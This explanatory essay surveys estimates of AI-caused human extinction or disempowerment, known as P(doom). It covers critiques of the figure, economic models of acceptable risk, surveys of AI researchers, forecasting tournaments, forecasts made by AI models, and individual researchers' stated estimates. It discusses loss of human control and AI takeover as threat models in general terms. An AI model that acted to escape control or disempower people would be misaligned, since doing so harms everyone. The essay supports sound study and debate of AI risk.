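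Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that scoring rules reward high guesses when a forecaster is unsure, because the rules penalize a missed event more than a false alarm. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a proper rule rewards reporting the mean of one's range. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be correct. The mean is 2.8%, which is higher than three of the four figures. It is the correct figure for anyone weighing expected losses, since the 10% case accounts for most of the danger.

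They don't examine reasons why forecasters' estimates might be too low, because they argue that people who want to restrict freedom must answer for upward bias. That is a rule about the burden of proof and doesn't measure the size of the risk.

They conclude that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high. This seems to be the most damaging reply, because a government that declines to restrict AI is also acting on a view of the risk, and calling the risk negligible is also an estimate, though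 a vaguer one.

A less successful reply, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities to be revised as evidence arrives. The theory explains how to revise a probability, but it doesn't require a citizen to accept someone else's.

The programmer Jake Gold raised the same worry after Hubinger's post. He granted that such probabilities can help technical people compare their beliefs, but objected that the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert's measurement. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. Hubinger did say that he "personally" thought it, but a reader who doesn't know what a credence is may still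 mistake the number for a measurement.

### Harford's objection

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what P(doom) estimates are for. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by having them define their predictions precisely and then waiting for a deadline to pass. Harford calls this approach "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. He sees more value in asking about smaller AI disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, because people can observe them and may learn something about the larger ones.

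Harford also doubts that an accurate figure would help much. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if their figure was perfectly accurate, it would not have helped them, because they had not seriously considered that the power might go into laptops and game consoles. They needed a set of scenarios, or in his words a science-fiction writer. Likewise, a government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would not know whether to guard laboratories against thieves, screen orders for synthetic DNA or forbid AI systems to improve themselves.

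He is right that a government can't use a single total to choose which of these to do. But it can't use scenarios alone to decide how much to spend on each. A ministry with ten vivid scenarios and money for three precautions has to judge which scenarios are likely, and it will do so with probabilities or with words such as "remote" that officials interpret differently. His objection is much weaker against separate estimates for each scenario than against P(doom) as a figure people quote in conversation.

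### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a different remedy. He thinks a single probability mixes randomness, which risk analysts call "aleatoric" uncertainty, with ignorance, which they call "epistemic" uncertainty.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Although a third of the sides you have seen have stars, the evidence supports a star on the next roll only to the degree 1/6, because you know of only one star among the six sides. Lohn calls this the Belief in a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones could have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, which corresponds to the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen all six, both would equal the ordinary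 probability.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the support for catastrophe, N is the support for no catastrophe, and I is the ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, with a star as the "catastrophe", the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts the triplet back to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which for the die is again 1/3.

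He applies this to two groups of forecasters, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, who gave probabilities of 25% and 0.1% for an AI catastrophe. The 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], the judgement of someone who has all the evidence she needs and thinks three quarters of it points to safety, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the judgement of someone who knows almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second. The two groups could even have the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they agree about the evidence *for* catastrophe, and their probabilities differ 250-fold because the sceptics think they have strong evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups the extra questions, so these triplets only show what is possible.

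Converting to a probability by dividing C by C + N assumes that what you don't know resembles what you do, but the unseen sides could have a different proportion of stars from the seen ones. Someone who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. When a person knows that little, the probability depends mostly on the rule they use to account for what they don't know.

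Lohn also describes ways to combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another 20%. If their remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance, neither has evidence against catastrophe, and their independent reasons for expecting it reinforce each other. The combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%. If the remainder is evidence of safety, the experts partly conflict. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on safety and 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, giving a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

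An analyst may also treat each expert as only 30% reliable. The first expert's [0.15, 0.85, 0] then becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7], and the second's becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| How the analyst reads the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is all ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is all evidence of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
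| The remainder is all evidence of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each is 30% reliable and both used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume experts have independent evidence. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and watch the same models, so logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, will usually suit their estimates better. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that people may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

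He proposes that officials keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. An official could use the answers to see whether more research might settle a dispute, but not to decide what to do in the meantime, because when little is known, catastrophe and safety are both highly plausible.

### Thresholds for action

A decision often needs a less precise estimate than the dispute over P(doom) suggests. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of that risk the precaution removes and by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds the cost. An official therefore needs to know only whether the probability is above a threshold, which is the cost divided by the product of the share removed and the loss.

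Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values the loss at about $10 million per average American life, the figure US agencies use when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Suppose a precaution would cost each American $850 and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. It would be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above 850 divided by 0.1 × 10 million, or 0.085%. People who think the risk is 1% and people who think it is 10% should both support it. If the precaution cost $85,000 instead, the threshold would be 8.5%, and only the second group should support it. The one-tenth reduction is also a guess, and perhaps harder to estimate than the probability.

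Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, works this out more carefully. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade, which spending could cut to 0.5% at best, and supposes that spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, without counting future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile under most of the assumptions he tries. Where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

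### How much risk would be worth taking

It is harder to decide whether to build the technology at all, because refusing means giving up its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a 1% chance of ending humanity each year it is used. He calls the 1% "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The AI should run as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, this means stopping when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

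How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income rises, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even at a coefficient of 1. Growth of 10% would then justify the risk only if a year of life were worth less than five years' consumption, and it is already worth six.

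Jones's second model assumes a one-time risk of extinction when AI is adopted. It calculates the largest risk worth accepting, which depends on the benefits AI would bring if all goes well.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
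| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In the lower rows, going from fast growth to infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, because people are already close to the limit of how much wealth can improve their lives. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, changes it a great deal. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra possessions do, so someone might reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in order to reduce their risk of dying from other causes.

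Jones does not claim to have found the right amount of risk. The model omits the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which could be better than both alternatives. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing, so they should accept less risk than the table gives.

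Growiec and Prettner get a much stricter answer from a related model. They assume that AI takes over the economy. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises to 30% a year; if not, everyone dies at once. With risk aversion of 1.5 and future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, they find that society should build such AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with risk aversion of 1 and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

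The 0.28% limit is strict largely because of how they value life. Working backwards from their results gives a value of about 430 years' consumption for a year of life today. Using Jones's figure of six instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit to about 16%. A 10% risk would be about 36 times the limit under their valuation but acceptable under his. Governments use values much closer to six, so the 0.28% is not a safe guide to what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would permit.

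They also estimate that, even at a coefficient of 1, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The estimate is for an economy growing at 30% a year, which would make up for a cut of that size in about seven years. Their broader conclusion, that the world spends too little on AI safety, doesn't depend on so large a figure. The world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and Jones's much more cautious calculation also supports spending far more.

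A person's P(doom) doesn't determine whether she should want AI built. Two people who both say 10% can disagree because one expects AI to cure ageing and the other expects only cheaper goods. By Jones's figures for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the first should want AI built and the second should not.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Astronomers who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would expect their warning to lower the chance of impact, because governments would try to deflect the asteroid. If the governments succeeded, the forecast would look like a false alarm, even though it was the reason the asteroid missed.

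P(doom) has the same difficulty. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction without strict government controls and a 5% chance with them, and governments will impose the controls only if a trusted forecaster publishes a figure above 10%. Any figure above 10% would lower the risk to 5%, and any other figure would leave it at 20%, so no single figure she published would be correct once governments had responded to it.

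A forecast can also help bring about the disaster it predicts. *If Anyone Builds It* says that people may have a high P(doom) because they think the world can prevent catastrophe but won't. Listeners who take them to mean that catastrophe is unavoidable may give up on preventing it. A company might similarly reason that someone will build the dangerous system anyway, so it may as well be first.

The forecaster in the example can avoid the problem by publishing both figures, 20% without controls and 5% with them. Neither becomes false when governments respond, and the difference between them is the forecaster's estimate of how much the controls would reduce the risk. As Christiano pointed out, companies would do some safety work even without controls. The clearest estimates would therefore compare particular policies, such as having or not having a law that requires outside safety tests, and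 assume that the companies' ordinary safety work continues in both cases.

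## How estimates differ across surveys, forecasters and named researchers

Few published estimates compare policies in this way. Survey organisers usually ask for a single figure, and the typical answer depends heavily on whom they ask. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%. At a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median estimate was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

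### AI researchers in 2023

Katja Grace, whose dinner party guests compared their values of P(doom), runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers through the Berkeley group AI Impacts. In October 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 of them took part.

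Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. In one, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, AI Impacts randomly assigned them one of three versions, all about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

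| Question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes: the long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 5% | 38% |
| General version: AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Control version: human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year version: AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The control version ought to have a lower median than the general version, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could ruin humanity. Instead, its median was twice as high. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers were inconsistent. The medians exaggerate this inconsistency because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version, and that small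 difference was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

The means also depend on the question. The mean was 9% for the five-outcome question and 14.4% for the 100-year version, even though the five-outcome question had no time limit and assumed that the machines would exist. The five-outcome question may have had a lower mean because it listed four other outcomes, which reminded people how else things could turn out.

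About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Senior researchers answered much like everyone else, which doesn't fit Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been describing people at the leading AI companies, whom the survey did not examine separately.

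AI Impacts also asked the five-outcome question in 2016 and 2022, and the median was 5% both times. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share answering at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. *If Anyone Builds It* still quotes the 48%. Another team asked 524 researchers the same question in 2019, and the median was 2%.

All these figures are old for this field. Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and they do not seem to have appeared since.

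### Non-response and wording

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than their colleagues, the results would overstate the profession's concern. Grace tried to prevent this by offering payment and by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

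She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was 5% too. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the figure, but we can learn little from it about sceptics who ignore such surveys altogether. In 2024 Grace asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Twelve answered, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

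The headline median could change if non-respondents were somewhat more sceptical than respondents. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. A gap of that size is quite possible. Even then, close to half of the profession would give at least a 5% chance to a disaster on the scale of extinction.

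Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording instead, arguing that questions framed around extinction encourage extreme answers. An experiment on the public, which accompanied the 2022 tournament, shows how large such effects can be. People asked for a percentage gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

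AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. A respondent who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. These points are reasonable, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. But people whose answers can change that much probably had no settled probability in mind before someone asked.

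The dates AI researchers forecast depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide. Given the 69-year gap, it would be unwise to read much into the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% one.

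### Forecasts of the death of a tenth of humanity

Researchers on several projects have asked about a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, has put versions of this question to three groups.

The oldest answers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, so on the long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters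 will say. This gives participants a reason to answer carefully, but they can win by correctly predicting the group's opinion even when the group is wrong.

The second group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year series of surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts from a range of fields, including 97 staff of policy think tanks, 60 economists and only 63 computer scientists. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

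The newest forecasters are AI models. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. Each model does its own research on the web and submits a probability with a short rationale, and AIRO publishes the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first set of forecasts, from 10 September.

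| Median forecaster | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 (old) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 (old) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
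| AIRO's four models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts think catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, and catastrophe by 2030 more than twelve times as likely. The scenarios only describe AI up to 2030, so the 2% in the slow row includes worlds where AI overtakes people in, say, the 2040s. If progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% from all causes and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow.

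The tournament recruited people who worked on existential risk and related subjects, while LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, so the fall from 12% among the tournament's AI experts to 5% among LEAP's doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The tournament's expert figures are also imprecise. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, but Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. Another group of AI experts recruited the same way could easily have produced a median twice or half as high.

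Both groups thought extinction from AI, which the organisers defined as a world population below 5,000, was much less likely than AI killing a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' median estimates were 3% for extinction and 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' were 0.38% and 2.13%. News reports sometimes quote 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the tournament's figures for extinction from *any* cause, as the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains.

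A person's estimate of the chance of mass death can be higher or lower than their P(doom), because humanity might recover from losing a tenth of its people, and might lose control of its future without any deaths. Someone who expects an AI takeover to be peaceful could, without contradiction, put the chance of mass death at 1% and P(doom) at 50%.

Forecasters who use the same threshold can still give very different estimates. When the undated LessWrong essay *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* appeared, the median forecast on Metaculus was a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point this century, from any cause. LEAP's experts put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100, also from any cause, at 10%. The Metaculus median is more than three times as high, even though its outcome is harder to reach because births make up for some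 of the deaths.

### How much the forecasters' records count for

Superforecasters, whose low P(doom) figures have reassured many readers, have a poor recent record on AI, although they are generally reliable on questions that resolve soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

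Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. But LEAP's experts give higher estimates of danger when they assume faster progress, and superforecasters probably do too. If the effect is equally large for superforecasters, one who assumed slow progress in 2022 and now assumed rapid progress would raise the 0.73% for 2050 fivefold, to a little under 4%. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

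AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to unusual questions, such as those that assume another event has already happened. The probability of a catastrophe in 2050 is an unusual question, and no model has a track record on it.

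AIRO's forecasts also come from a narrow group of models. Its rules allow only one model per family, but two of the four are OpenAI's (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two are Anthropic's (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median is 6%, so the other two must both be at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models choose their own web searches, so they may well find earlier human forecasts. Their 12.3% for 2100 is therefore not independent support for the tournament experts' 12%.

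The dashboard is most useful for following changes, because AIRO runs every week with the same definitions, which no group of busy experts will do. It also asks the models how their forecasts would change if AI improved faster over the next six months than they expected. In September, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own range. Some of the weekly movement may be noise. Harford's column, from about two weeks after the launch, gives AIRO's 2050 figure as less than 5% rather than 6%.

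### Lower thresholds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Michael Noetel's team took 272 experts from 37 countries through three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. LEAP's experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by the same year.

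The two groups define catastrophe very differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the Delphi definition as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold. The financial condition is far easier to meet. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. AI-assisted fraud might therefore meet the definition without any deaths if losses can accumulate over the five years.

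Even assuming practical precautions, Noetel's experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. They put all 24 risks above 5%. Adding these percentages together could count the same disaster more than once. For example, a cyberattack that let a general seize power would fall under at least three of the risks.

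LEAP's panellists also estimated the risk of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about these events, but they seem to think that very few accidents or attacks would grow into a global catastrophe. Some panellists argued that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

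Results from panels of this kind can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected because it presented panellists' predictions of how other panellists would answer as probabilities of the event itself. Someone who thinks an outcome unlikely may still expect many other panellists to choose it.

### AI safety leaders

The highest median comes from people who work on reducing existential risk. Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

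The question does not mention AI, so someone who included five percentage points for nuclear war was answering it correctly, though most attendees presumably had AI in mind. Attendees also disagreed about disempowerment. One excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad.

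The selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected among forecasters is bound to be strong in a group that works on existential risk, and this event was also invitation-only. A critic of the published results argued that the organisers had chosen people who largely agreed with one another, and guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but pointed out that the answers ranged widely. However, no answer was below 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023.

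Organisers who choose participants for their opinions can get almost any result. To study why people disagree, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* recruited 22 people from opposite sides, with median estimates of 20% on one side and 0.12% on the other. A single median for all 22 would mostly have reflected how many people the institute invited from each side.

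Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to work on making it more capable, and so never publish at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Estimating the risk also requires judging both what the next model can do and how governments behave in an emergency, and an expert on one may know very little about the other.

The gap between the summit's median and its mean comes from a minority with very high estimates, including nine people at 70% or above. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 26%. If the most worried person came down from 90% to 35%, the mean would fall to about 15% and the median would stay at 5%. The median describes a typical respondent well, but it is unaffected by how worried the upper half are. An official weighing expected losses should use the mean if all five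 seem equally likely to be right, though a few careless answers can distort it. If one respondent in twenty typed 100% without thinking, those answers alone would contribute five percentage points to the mean.

### Estimates by named people

Individuals usually give their figures in interviews and posts, where they don't have to define the question. The table covers most of the range and marks estimates from before 2025 as old, since the person may have changed their mind.

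| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | April 2024 (old) | Under 0.01% | AI wipes us out | None; "less likely than an asteroid" |
| 15, founder of 15.ai | September 2026 | Under 1% | Human extinction | By 2100, counting on people to intervene |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
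| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 (old) | 20% | "Catastrophic", including misuse | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | October 2026 | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves, with AI as one cause | Depends on the definition of doom |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 (old) | 5–50% | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
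| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 (old) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, Resolution | October 2026 | 50% | Everyone dies | If someone builds superintelligence |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 2024 (old) | Over 50%; 10–20% after deferring to others | "Existential threat" | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 70–80% | "Doom" | None in his 2023 statement, which gave 70% |
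| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Undated | Over 99.9% | "Doom" | Within 100 years |

Only 15, Hubinger, Legg and Christiano specify both an outcome and a period, and Legg's and Christiano's periods begin when someone builds a certain kind of AI. No two of the four therefore answered quite the same question, and an average of the column would be meaningless.

The figures also change as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute says that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but in the remark Axios quoted, he mentioned neither extinction nor a date. "Really, really badly" could easily include a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever. One popular online list dates Legg's estimate to May 2025, but he gave it in a 2011 interview, before language models like today's existed. The same list gives "more than 0%" for Sam Altman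 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is true of nearly everybody and less informative than Altman's own description of the risk as big enough to take seriously.

Interviewers can also change the question. One asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability of her own death from AI before 2100. She answered about 20%, "off the top of my head", according to If Anyone Builds It. This is not strictly an estimate of extinction, because she could die in an AI-assisted attack that killed a few thousand people. It is arguably a better question for most people, because they find it easier to think about their own death than about human extinction.

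Some people give a range so wide that it barely answers the question. In 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, accepted an interviewer's suggestion of 10% to 90%. He was ruling out confidence in either direction, so listing his estimate as the midpoint, 50%, would imply a precision he had avoided. Others give more definite estimates but have changed them substantially. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his P(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

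## What explains the disagreement

Published estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions, but a large gap remains when they answer the same one. The adversarial collaboration that produced medians of 20% and 0.12% gave all 22 participants the same written definition. AI had to cause human extinction by 2100, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A peaceful AI takeover didn't count, so including disempowerment cannot explain the worried half's 20% median.

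In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. To find eleven concerned participants, the researchers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also met an opponent by video, and each had to summarise the other's views.

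The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. These changes were small, and debate had little to do with them. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

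Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Familiarity with the arguments

Perhaps sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship on which Field ran the survey.

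Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews with AI researchers. AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives seven of the statements, slightly shortened.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
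|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
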